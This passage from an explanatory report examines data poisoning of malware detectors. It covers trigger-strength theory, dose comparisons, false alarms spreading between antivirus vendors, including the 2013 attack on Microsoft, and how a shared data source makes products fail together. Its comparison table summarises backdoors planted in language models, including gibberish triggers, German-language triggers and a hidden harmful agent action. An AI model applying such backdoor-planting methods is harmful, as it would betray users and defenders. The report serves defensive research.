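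Something else must therefore explain the constant number. The trigger phrase may have been so unusual that it was stronger than necessary even for the largest model. Or the explanation may be how the models were trained. The theory assumes the best fit to all the data at once, so every clean sample weakens the poison's effect. A language model instead updates its parameters batch by batch, as in the simplified calculation above, and most clean batches contain no information about the trigger.

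The experiments behind the theory were also run under conditions far from those of a large language model. The measured exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4, but the researchers mostly used artificial points that matched the averages and spread of image datasets. Their values of π ranged from 1% to 36%. Ordinary neural networks did need a weaker trigger when they could learn features, but this supports the general conclusion more than the exact exponents.

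### When a stronger trigger backfires

The theory above assumes that the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) kept the strength in use fixed and varied only the strength in training. As that strength increased, the attack success rate first rose and then fell.

Suppose a linear model has to add 5 points to the score of the poisoned samples to match their labels. If the training trigger has a strength of 10, a weight of 0.5 is enough. An attacker who can later use only a trigger of strength 2 then gains just 1 point. If the training trigger had also had a strength of 2, the model would have needed a weight of 2.5, and the attacker would have gained all 5 points. But a very weak training trigger fails because the poisoned samples look so much like correctly labelled ones that the model cannot fit both.

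For models that minimise squared errors, Flynn and colleagues proved that the learned weight on the trigger is approximately

```
weight = A α / (B + C α²)
```

where A, B and C are positive numbers that do not depend on α. The weight peaks at α = √(B/C). If all three equal 1, it is 0.5 at α = 1, 0.4 at α = 2 and 0.24 at α = 4. Accuracy on clean data rises with α, because conspicuous poisoned samples interfere less with the rest. A defender who saw accuracy improve after retraining would have no reason to suspect poison. The researchers found the same patterns in ResNet-18, a neural network for images, when they poisoned 5% of its training data.

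The results of both theoretical papers favour triggers along directions in which clean data varies little, which fits the use of rare feature values in malware triggers. Flynn and colleagues found that triggers work best along the directions with the least variation. In Seddik and Seddik's formula, the required strength is proportional to the data's spread along a main axis of variation, so directions with less variation require less strength. However, Seddik and Seddik write that directions with more variation are easier for the attacker, which contradicts their formula.

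Neither theory covers malware directly. Many features of a program are either present or absent, so strength has no exact equivalent, though the closest is probably the number of features in the trigger. In both papers, the attacker also changes the labels of poisoned samples, which an attacker on a labelling service often cannot do.

### Comparing results across studies

The table below sets the main results side by side. Where a training-set size says "about", it follows from the published counts and ratios.

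| Study | Poisoned samples | Share | Training set | Goal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | 6,000 files | 1% | 600,000 files | Let any malware with a 16-feature trigger pass | Decision trees missed 100%, neural network 63.2% |
| Shapira and colleagues | About 52,000 files | 8.7% | About 600,000 files | Let one chosen piece of malware pass | Decision trees' detection of the target fell to 0% |
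| *Jigsaw Puzzle* | About 100 apps | 0.1% | About 100,000 apps | Let one malware family pass | Missed 74.2–97.9% with the trigger |
| Yang and colleagues, Windows programs | About 100 per target, 6,000 in total | 0.06% per target, 3.7% in total | About 160,000 files | Get 60 chosen files misclassified | 92.08% of targets wrong |
| Lan and colleagues, one app | 5 copies | 0.015% | About 33,000 apps | Cause a false alarm on one app | Four of five detectors flagged it in every run at the looser cut-off |
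| Lan and colleagues, general damage | About 330 apps | 1% | About 33,000 apps | Make the detector worse overall | Lost 1.3–11.6 points of recall at the stricter cut-off |
| Lee and colleagues | About 109 functions | 0.5% | 21,854 functions | Hide vulnerable code | Missed 84.5–99.4%, against 51–63% for clean models |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens | 260 billion tokens | Gibberish after a trigger | Worked at this and all smaller sizes |
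| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | 50–90 examples | 0.05–9% | 1,000–100,000 examples | Answer in German after a trigger | Success above 80% |
| *SilentCall* | About 1,000 conversations | 24–56% | About 1,800–4,200 conversations | Add a hidden harmful action | Success above 90% became common |

The counts in the table range from five to about 52,000, but they can't be used alone to compare how easy the attacks are, because the attacks had different goals and the samples differ in size. The five copies all resembled one app and changed the verdict on that app alone, while a backdoor for any malware has to work on files that look nothing like each other. A poisoned document held about 1,680 tokens on average, and a poisoned function may be a few lines long.

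Most rows in the table do not give the minimum effective dose either. Severi and colleagues reached 97.5% against the decision trees with 0.25% poison, a quarter of the amount listed. Only a few studies varied the dose finely enough to find where an attack starts to work, and they defined success differently. The models also behaved differently before poisoning. The clean code models already missed more than half the vulnerable functions, whereas a clean language model does not write gibberish after the trigger.

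The attackers' control over training also differed between studies. In the agent experiment, they controlled the whole training process. In the malware studies, the researchers put the poison directly into the training set, often as edited rows of features, so a real attack would probably need more uploads than the table indicates.

One comparison within the Android experiments suggests that the poisoned share of the training data matters when the aim is general damage. The neural network lost 20.4 points of recall when eight of 800 training apps (1%) were poisoned, but 11.6 points when about 330 apps in the larger training set were poisoned. If only the number of poisoned apps mattered, the 330 should have done more harm. This is weak evidence because the network's results varied a great deal between runs, but it fits the idea that clean data counteracts random wrong labels more than it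 counteracts a rare trigger.

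## How bad samples and verdicts pass from one vendor to another

In most of the experiments above, researchers put poisoned data directly into one training set. In practice, a vendor that receives a bad sample or reaches a wrong verdict may also pass it on to competitors. Harmless files have spread through the antivirus industry this way several times, until many products flagged them as malware. There is much less public evidence that poisoning has made a detector in use miss attacks.

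### The channels

Vendors also share data outside VirusTotal. Reuters reported in August 2015 that the growing number of malicious programs had led security companies to license each other's engines and swap samples, as well as send suspicious files to services such as VirusTotal.

The most direct connection between vendors is a licensed engine. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, reports that 11 products use the BitDefender engine to varying degrees, often together with their own technology. ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine, while ALYac and Qihoo 360 each combine several engines. If BitDefender's engine wrongly flagged the invoicing program, some of those 11 products would probably flag it too, even though no vendor had copied another's verdict.

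Samples also travel through threat feeds, which are streams of suspicious files, internet addresses and other signs of attack. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) traced how samples spread in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*. They built harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and contacted the researchers' servers whenever someone ran them, then submitted a different one to each of 30 vendors and platforms. Somebody ran 20 of the 30 programs, nearly always within half an hour. About one submission in six led to sharing with another organisation. The program given to one platform reached up to 37 other organisations, while most antivirus companies passed nothing on.

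Four central organisations did most of the redistribution. One antivirus company regularly sent files to one of them, apparently after a delay of about two days, and that set off a new round of analysis elsewhere. Companies shared the programs themselves less often than the internet addresses the programs contacted. A company that gets only the address can't examine the program that contacted it. The experiment shows where samples go and who runs them, but not whether anyone trains a detector on them.

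Detection rules also spread by copying. Many analysts write theirs in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files, which platforms including VirusTotal, Cisco and Kaspersky support. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million rules, many of them copies, from 1,853 public repositories. Rules by ten authors accounted for 80% of adoptions by other repositories. The median delay between a rule's first appearance and its adoption elsewhere was 4.2 years, and the median repository had been inactive for 782 days. An error in a popular rule could therefore survive in copies long after its author had corrected the original. The study measured copying between repositories, so it does not show how many commercial products use these rules.

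The last channel is product testing, which also gives vendors a reason to copy. Kaspersky explained in Securelist's *On the way to better testing* (2010) that testers often scanned hundreds of thousands of files and could check only some of them by hand. They classified the rest by their source and by how many scanners flagged them. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from Kaspersky's rival ESET, mentions a test that counted a file as malware if at least four scanners flagged it. If four products wrongly flagged the invoicing program in such a test, a fifth product that correctly left it alone would lose points, and its vendor could improve the score by adding the same false alarm.

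### Measuring agreement and copying

Zhu and colleagues recorded the daily verdicts of 65 engines on 14,423 Windows files for more than a year. Sixteen of the engines fell into five groups, with almost identical verdicts within each group. The largest group contained BitDefender, GData, ESET-NOD32, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, any two engines in this group gave nearly the same sequence of daily verdicts for 98% of the files. Some agreement was easy because about half the files had no detections on the first day, but the other 49 engines did not agree this closely with one another.

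Common ownership or a licence explains three of the five groups, including the one with Avast and AVG, which merged in 2016. It does not fully explain the group of Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee products, because three different companies ran them.

To look for copying, Zhu and colleagues measured how often one engine followed another. If engine A changes its verdict on 100 files, and engine B makes the same change within a week on 30 of them, A's influence on B is 0.3. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure followed many other engines, but no engine led all the rest. Engines also sometimes moved towards a verdict that another engine had held for at least a week. This effect was weak, but stronger for changes from harmless to malicious than for the reverse.

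This suggests copying but does not prove it. Two vendors may receive the same new sample and reach the same conclusion independently. An engine that often changes its verdicts will also follow others by chance, and more than half of the changes were reversed the next day. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) nevertheless summarises the work as showing that label copying is widespread in the industry, which the timing cannot establish. The same paper reports that an earlier study of 734,000 programs found groups of highly correlated engines among the roughly 80 it covered, but no overall consensus.

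Engines can also make the same mistake without copying each other, because they use similar shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues obfuscated two harmless programs, disguising their code the way some legitimate companies do to protect it. About 75% of the engines flagged at least some of the resulting files.

A shared malware name can be better evidence of copying than a shared verdict of "malicious", since two vendors are unlikely to invent the same wrong name. Agreement on such details is also rarer. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022) found that fewer of VirusTotal's web address scanners closely agreed on the type of attack than on whether an address was malicious.

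Dataset builders try to correct for the ties between vendors that they know about. When Joyce and colleagues count the five detections EMBER2024 requires, they account for ties such as licensed engines, company acquisitions and public agreements to share data. If all 11 products that use BitDefender's engine flagged the invoicing program because of one error in that engine, a simple count would give 11 detections. The EMBER2024 rule would count them as one, four short of the threshold. The tool that assigns EMBER2024's family names, described in *ClarAVy* (2025), similarly counts related products as a single vote when they give a file the same name.

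These corrections depend on public information about which vendors work together. A product that copies an unrelated competitor's verdict without disclosing it still counts as an independent source. Microsoft and Cyren would also count as independent sources if no one had documented a tie between them.

### Harmless files that many vendors flagged

Kaspersky directly tested whether other vendors would copy its verdicts, in an experiment it presented to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. The company created 20 harmless files and made its own product flag ten of them. Over the next few days it repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, other companies, as many as 14, were flagging all ten files that Kaspersky had falsely flagged.

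Later accounts differ on the number of files. Reuters reported ten, but in a 2015 statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Denies Faking Malware to Hurt Competitors*, the company said it had uploaded 20. Kaspersky's original account explains the difference, since the company uploaded 20 files and falsely marked ten of them.

The ten unmarked files could have served as a control. If other vendors had flagged them too, the likely cause would have been the files themselves rather than Kaspersky's verdict. But Securelist gave no result for them. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (2015) quotes Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, as writing in 2012 that vendors had picked up only the marked files. That would supply the missing result, but the quotation is second-hand and describes a joint test with a German magazine, so it is weak support.

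ESET, whose product had flagged none of the files, doubted that the experiment showed as much copying as the headlines implied. Several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten files. Another had flagged all ten, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. Kaspersky accepted that overly cautious automatic rules had probably caused some of the detections, but still thought that vendors' use of each other's scanners had influenced the results. ESET agreed about the general problem, and an analyst from each company wrote in Securelist's *Cascading false positives* that false alarms pass from vendor to vendor and distort product tests.

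ESET also reported that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same software and settings as the test files. It suggested that a vendor might have written a rule from those files, and that the rule also matched other programs. If so, the false verdict had spread to files that nobody had marked, much as it would through a trained detector.

An accident two months later is better evidence of copying. In March 2010, Panda Security, another antivirus company, published a harmless program that its own product flagged on purpose, so that customers could check their connection to its servers. On 20 March, Kaspersky flagged the program as Bredolab, an unrelated malware family. By the end of May, Panda had listed 22 more products that flagged it, counting products from the same company separately, and 14 of them used the name Bredolab.

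Shared engines may account for some of those 14 cases, but independent analysis is very unlikely to have produced the same wrong name so often. The mistake spread from Kaspersky, which had complained of copying in January. Kaspersky removed the detection after Panda's account appeared.

Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, sent two slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged the files, and a week later half of all the products did. Dr.Web itself never flagged them, so the test did not depend on any vendor deliberately giving a false verdict. Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, described the test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015) more than three years after it took place.

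Sharov concluded that many vendors simply follow others. The increase fits that explanation, but the changes to the files had already triggered seven products, so other products may have reacted to the same features. Sharov also had a commercial interest in the conclusion and gave no list of products or dates. The test is weaker evidence of copying than Panda's dated list, which shows the same wrong name repeated.

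### The 2013 attack on Microsoft

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began identifying three legitimate programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, a service from Epson and a small file utility. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), a paper by two Microsoft employees, reports that the false alarms affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours and then looked for the cause.

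Someone had sent harmless programs containing fragments of antivirus signatures to VirusTotal. Hundreds had reached Microsoft's systems the day before the false alarms. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), the slides from a talk at an industry conference that October, gives a fuller account. It reports about 300 of these programs between 6 March and 12 April, none of which Microsoft had ever seen on a customer's machine.

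Microsoft's automated system gathered samples from customers and other companies. It classified each file using its own analysis and other vendors' verdicts, then wrote a signature for it. The system mistook the altered programs for disguised malware and based a signature on code from the original, harmless software, so the signature also matched the genuine programs. Although a signature is not a statistical model, the error arose much as it does in a poisoned classifier, with a wrong label on an altered copy producing a rule that also covered the original.

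Many other vendors shared the altered files and wrote signatures for them, and one of Microsoft's partners raised a false alarm because of a copied signature. A second wave of about 2,000 junk files, which were not working programs, began on 29 April. Some contained signature fragments that prompted trusted vendors to flag them. Vendors again shared the files and wrote signatures for them, and Microsoft narrowly avoided another false alarm.

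Two of the crafted files appeared in the August test collection of AV-Test, a German organisation that compares antivirus products. Its head, Andreas Marx, investigated and found that vendors gave files to collection services, which supplied both testers and other vendors. Testers selected from the files but ultimately trusted the vendors that had supplied them. Batchelder and Jia warned that including such files in a test set makes them seem more important and encourages vendors to add useless detections.

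Microsoft responded with several changes:

- Its system now looked for harmless files that someone had altered in this way, and it gave them only narrow signatures.
- One type of signature that could match unrelated files by accident now also required an exact match of the file's digital fingerprint.
- Staff monitored reports from customers' machines for signs of manipulation.
- The company's sample-sharing requirements now asked partners to state where their files came from.
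- Automated rules stopped giving credit for detections, which had made a file seem more suspicious because other products flagged it.

The last two changes address the spread of bad samples and verdicts between companies, and Microsoft also worked with other vendors on this. Its engineers thought the attackers had mainly been testing how the industry's systems worked. The engineers searched the previous three months for signs that someone had used the same weakness to target a specific program, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

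This is the industry's best-documented case of contamination, because the engineers who repaired the system described what happened. It shows that outsiders can use a public service to get crafted files into several vendors' automated systems and cause errors on customers' machines. But the errors were false alarms, and the published account describes a system that wrote signatures automatically. It gives no evidence that a trained classifier learned from the files.

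### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly tricking competitors into flagging harmless files. They said it had done this on and off for more than ten years, most intensively from 2009 to 2013. Kaspersky staff allegedly studied rival products, altered important programs to look infected, and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees also said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies he believed were copying his software.

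Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign. It described the 2010 experiment as a one-time test that it had made public. It said it was also a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party manipulated its product into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

The report does not prove the accusation. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer case. Liam O'Murchu of Symantec, which had investigated the attacks, wrote that the company had suspects but that Kaspersky was not among them. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, which tests antivirus products, told SecurityWeek that a vendor would gain little from such a campaign. Avast's chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, had earlier suspected well-equipped malware writers who wanted to have fun at the industry's expense.

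The evidence that someone was attacking these companies is much stronger. Avast found a large range of altered network drivers. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, said bad samples came in waves, usually four a year for about four years, ending in early 2013. The waves stopped after AVG introduced special filters and improved its engine.

Security executives told Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem by 2015, partly because companies trusted competitors' verdicts less readily. Hawes had seen the same trend with false alarms from Virus Bulletin's tests, which used to appear in other products very quickly but had done so considerably less often in the previous year or two. The cases from 2010 to 2013 are therefore a poor guide to how often vendors copy verdicts today. Later measurements by Zhu and colleagues and by Galloway and colleagues show that many connections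 remain, but not how often a false verdict still passes between vendors.

### Confirmed cases of missed attacks

All these cases produced false alarms. An attacker who wants malware to get through needs the detector to miss it, and no public case confirms that poisoned training data has caused such a miss in a malware detector in use. Yang and colleagues made detectors miss chosen malware, but only in the laboratory.

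The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. Customers complain when their printer stops working, and Batchelder needed only about six hours to find the cause. When a detector misses malware, nobody complains until the victim discovers the attack. Even then, investigators would have to show that poisoned training files caused the miss, rather than the ordinary difficulty of recognising new malware. Outsiders rarely have access to the training data they would need to show this.

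The closest published malware case is the set of ransomware variants on VirusTotal mentioned earlier, which also appears in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), somebody submitted the variants within a short time, and they shared 74% to 98% of their code.

*added VirusTotal case-study*, the text that introduced the case to the catalogue, reports that several vendors began to classify the files as members of the ransomware family. It also states that the files poisoned the data used to train models to identify this ransomware, but it names no affected model and does not compare a detector before and after the poisoning. The case is therefore weak evidence that a trained detector was damaged and no evidence that an attack was missed.

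Attempts to manipulate Gmail's spam filter are closer in aim. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, described them in *Attacks against machine learning*. Users can report that a message is not spam, and the filter can learn from those reports. Some of the most advanced spammer groups exploited this by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

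The spammers were manipulating labels to get unwanted messages past a trained system that millions of people used. The evidence of these attempts is strong because it comes from the company under attack, but Bursztein did not say whether any of them made the filter miss more spam. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that judges senders' reputations, so shifting one model might not have been enough. The spammers sent their false reports directly to Google, so the case does not show an error spreading between vendors.

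## Why a shared source makes vendors fail together

Some organisations check files with several security products, expecting one to catch what another misses. If five products each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, all five will miss about three attacks in ten million. That calculation doesn't hold when the vendors get training data from the same upstream source, because one successful poisoning can then make every product miss the attacker's chosen file.

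### A model of joint misses

Suppose n products check a file, and the attack gets through only if all of them miss it. Let q be the chance that someone has poisoned the shared source for this target. Let p be the chance that a product misses the target when the source is clean, and r the chance that it does so after the poisoning. Then

```
P(all n miss) = (1 − q) p^n + q r^n
```

The formula assumes that the source is the only link between the products' misses, so the misses are independent once the state of the source is known. The inputs n = 5, p = 0.05, q = 0.01 and r = 0.9 are illustrative, because nobody has measured q or r for commercial products.

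```
one product misses:            0.99 × 0.05   + 0.01 × 0.9    =  5.85%
all five miss:                 0.99 × 0.05^5 + 0.01 × 0.9^5  =  0.59%
all five miss, independently:  0.0585^5                      =  0.00007%
```

Each vendor's miss rate rises from 5% to 5.85%, a change the vendor could easily mistake for ordinary variation. But all five products miss the target together 0.59% of the time. If their errors were independent, with the same individual miss rates, all five would miss together less than once in a million attacks, so the shared source makes a joint miss about 8,600 times as likely.

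If only m of the n products use the source, the last term becomes q r^m p^(n−m). Each product that doesn't use the source reduces that term by a factor of r/p, which is 18 in this example.

| Products that use the shared source | Attacks that all five miss, per million |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5,905 |
| 4 | 328 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 0 | 0.3 |

With two products outside the source, the joint miss rate is about 0.002%. Even if q, the chance of poisoning, were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, about 59 attacks per million would get past all five products, nearly 190 times as many as if their errors were independent.

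### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers met a similar problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and a voting system takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this by running 27 versions of one program, prepared separately at two universities, on a million inputs each. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected if errors were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

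The programmers had not copied from each other, but they all found the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, build on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that even independently developed versions fail dependently. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. For two versions written by the same method,

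```
P(both fail on a random input) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)
```

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. Independent failures would give only the (E[θ])² term. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes models that explain common failures through variation in the operating environment. The state of a shared source can have the same effect. In the example above, θ is 0.05 while the source is clean and 0.9 after the poisoning. For two products, the joint miss rate is the square of θ's average (0.34%) plus its variance (0.72%), or 1.06%.

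When two versions are written by different methods, the covariance between the two methods' difficulties replaces the variance. Littlewood and Miller found that using different methods makes simultaneous failure less likely. If the inputs that were hard for one method were easy for the other, the covariance would be negative, and joint failures would be even rarer than if the versions failed independently. In this model, a product that does not use the poisoned source has zero covariance with the others.

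Salako and Strigini (2013) note in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures* that most models of this kind assume developers work in strict isolation. But some antivirus vendors license the same engine or follow one another's verdicts. If three of the five products ran the same engine, those three would act as one product. With a clean source, about 125 attacks per million would then get past all five, instead of 0.3.

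AI coding agents have made the 1985 experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

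Changing the programming language hardly reduced joint failures. Shape of Code counted them within each language and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. At least 416 of the 429 inputs must therefore have caused two or more programs to fail in every language. Ron and colleagues traced many joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and list shared training data as another possible influence.

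Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, and a group of three failed on an average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs' errors had been independent, the average would have been less than one failure per group.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared solutions from twelve language models to 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all the solutions came from the same model, that 44% fell to below 30%. Mixing models helped much more than varying the language or the instructions. For security products, this suggests that using different models makes failures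 less correlated but not independent, though neither experiment involved malware or poisoned data.

### How often antivirus engines miss the same malware

Antivirus engines also miss the same files without any known poisoning. For *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues used VirusTotal to scan 1,599 malware samples from 2008 with 32 engines. The samples came from honeypots, decoy systems that attract attacks, and the researchers resubmitted each sample daily for up to 30 days. They excluded the six weakest engines, each of which had missed more than 10% of its tests.

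None of the remaining 26 engines caught every sample. But 25% of pairs and 52% of groups of three did, counting a sample as caught if any engine in the group detected it. No sample escaped more than 14 engines on any one day.

*Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the study with 922 samples collected in August 2012 and kept 35 engines. Under 12% of pairs of engines and under 24% of groups of three caught every sample. At least one sample escaped 31 of the 35 engines.

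Independent errors cannot explain why 31 of the 35 engines missed that sample. Each engine missed at most 1.3% of its tests, and if errors at that rate were independent, 31 engines would miss the same file less than once in 10^50 tests. At least four of the eight best engines must have missed the sample, although none of those eight missed more than about two of its roughly 20,000 tests.

*Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) analyses the 2008 samples more closely and shows the uneven difficulty that the theory describes. The ten best engines detected at least three quarters of the samples every time, but they missed the hardest ones at least half the time. Some of these were as hard for the ten best engines as for the full set of 32 engines.

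Adding engines still brought large gains. In the 2011 analysis, the share of groups that missed at least one sample fell from 75% for pairs to 13% for groups of five and 0.1% for groups of ten. This is faster than a simple exponential decline, but it does not show that the engines' errors were independent, because the calculation counts groups of engines, not files. If no sample escapes more than 14 engines, every group of 15 will catch every sample, however correlated the misses are. Simulations by Bishop and colleagues in 2012 suggested that differences between the engines' miss rates mattered more than dependence between the engines, except perhaps for the rarest failures.

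These tests covered only the scanners on VirusTotal, not complete products, and only samples from attacks that honeypots could record. The newer EMBER2024 data also includes 6,315 files that all of the roughly 70 engines initially missed, which Joyce and colleagues set aside as a challenge. Even if each engine missed half of all new malware, all of them would miss the same file only about once in 10^21 files if their errors were independent.

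Ordinary joint misses are therefore much more common than the term p^n implies, and the 8,600-fold increase in the worked example is too high as a practical estimate. But the added risk from poisoning, q r^n, does not depend on how often products fail together when the source is clean. The formula assumes only that their misses are independent after the poisoning. If some targets are easier to protect than others, products will miss those targets together even more often than r^n predicts.

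### What makes r high across different products

Poisoned files can raise r only if enough of them enter a vendor's training set. Suppose each vendor has an 80% chance of collecting enough, and its product then misses the target 92% of the time. If the other vendors keep their ordinary 5% miss rate, then

```
r = 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.746
```

All five products would then miss the target about 0.23% of the time, less than half the figure in the main example.

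Very different models can learn the same error from shared labels, because training fits each model to those labels. In the Windows experiment by Yang and colleagues, eight detectors trained on the same poisoned data misclassified 92.08% of the targets on average.

The results for malware alone give a lower limit on how often all eight detectors failed together, which that average does not show. The detectors missed the malware targets in 232 of 240 tests, or 96.66%. The other eight tests involved at most eight files, so at least 22 of the 30 malware targets got past every detector. This is good evidence that r can be high for models with different features, but weaker evidence about products, because every detector in the experiment received all the poisoned files and none had a vendor's private data or other defences.

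A detector cannot learn a backdoor trigger that its features do not record, so two vendors with different feature sets may respond differently to the same poisoned files. Severi and colleagues designed a trigger on a neural network that also worked against decision trees, but both models used the EMBER features. Label manipulation depends less on the choice of features because the mislabelled copies are nearly identical to the target.

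Researchers in other fields call this risk algorithmic monoculture, which Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes as reliance on the same algorithms or components. The concern is that the same people may get a bad outcome from every system that evaluates them. A developer would be in a similar position if every antivirus product flagged their harmless program.

Language models provide evidence that systems from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both answered wrongly on one leaderboard dataset, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Shared architectures and providers contributed to the correlation, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even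 when they shared neither.

The 60% figure does not apply to malware detectors. They usually choose between two labels, so two detectors that are both wrong about a file always give it the same label. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same file.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.77 on average, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of that correlation has nothing to do with the models' training, because an event that surprises everyone will make even forecasters who know different things wrong in the same direction. None of this research on language models measures r, since nobody had deliberately poisoned a common source, but it weakens the assumption that a different company's model will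 make different errors.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* describes an opposing view, called model multiplicity, which holds that many models can solve a task about equally well and still disagree on individual cases. Two malware detectors with the same accuracy may well differ on a file that neither classifies confidently, but they are less likely to differ on a file whose closest training examples all carry the same wrong label.

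### Private data, other defences and the benefits of sharing

An r of 0.9 assumes that the poisoned classifier almost always decides the result, but commercial products have other ways to catch malware. Vendors also hold their own files, and correctly labelled samples that resemble the target counteract the poisoned copies. Behavioural detection can stop a program after it starts, even if the classifier judged the file harmless, and a human analyst may recognise an attack that both missed. Because r is raised to the nth power, even a moderate reduction in r makes a large difference when every vendor achieves it.

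| r | Each product misses | Attacks that all five miss, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.85% | 5,905 |
| 0.5 | 5.45% | 313 |
| 0.3 | 5.25% | 25 |

If behavioural detection caught two thirds of the attacks that a poisoned classifier let through, r would fall from 0.9 to 0.3, and the joint miss rate would fall by a factor of more than 200. This assumes that the behavioural systems catch different attacks. If they also learned from the shared labels, or all overlooked the same technique, the gain would be smaller. One product with strong defences of its own can also protect the customer, if the customer acts on its alarm when the other four raise none.

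Sharing also improves ordinary detection. Bishop and colleagues point out that VirusTotal passed every sample in their study to all the participating vendors, which improved detection across the engines. In the model, shared data lowers p, the ordinary miss rate. Poisoning adds q(r − p), or 0.85 percentage points, to each product's miss rate. If the shared source lowers p by more than that, a customer with a single product is better off when the vendor uses the source.

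The balance is different for a customer with five products. Suppose each product missed 8% of attacks without shared data. If those misses were independent, all five products would miss about three attacks per million, compared with 5,905 in the main example, where they share the source. Each product's miss rate without sharing would have to reach 36% before all five missed that many. The real threshold would be lower because ordinary misses are correlated, but the comparison shows how sharing can help each vendor's customers while making the vendors' failures more likely to coincide.

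A shared source can also speed up correction. If one vendor discovers a bad sample and reports it, the service can warn all the others, and the target is exposed for less time. Halving that time would halve q for an attack at a random moment, and would nearly halve the joint risk in the example. Joyce and colleagues' challenge files show that the industry does correct complete misses. But if a classifier has already been trained on the old verdict, its vendor still has to retrain it after the verdict is corrected.

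Vendors' products can also stop detecting malware they once caught. During the 23 days of the 2012 study by Cukier and colleagues, Comodo's engine stopped detecting 139 samples and AhnLab's stopped detecting 105. The researchers suggest that vendors may have removed or merged signatures to reduce false alarms or speed up scanning. Customers who use several products have some protection against such lapses, unless all the vendors make the same change.

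### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes affected hospitals, airlines and banks, among other organisations. The fault did not involve poisoned training data.

The outage resembles the poisoning model in that organisations with nothing else in common failed on the same morning because they depended on the same supplier. But each customer knew that it ran CrowdStrike's software, and the crashes revealed the fault at once. An organisation that ran another vendor's product on some of its computers could keep those working. A second vendor gives much less protection against a poisoned source if both vendors train on it, and customers may not know that they do. A missed attack also causes no crash to alert them.

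### What customers and insurers can infer

A customer can reasonably feel safer each time another product clears a file, but if the products share a source, later verdicts add less information than earlier ones. The table uses the main example's inputs to show the chance that the next product also misses a malicious target.

| Products that have already missed the target | Chance that the next one misses it |
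|---|---|
| 0 | 5.85% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 90% |

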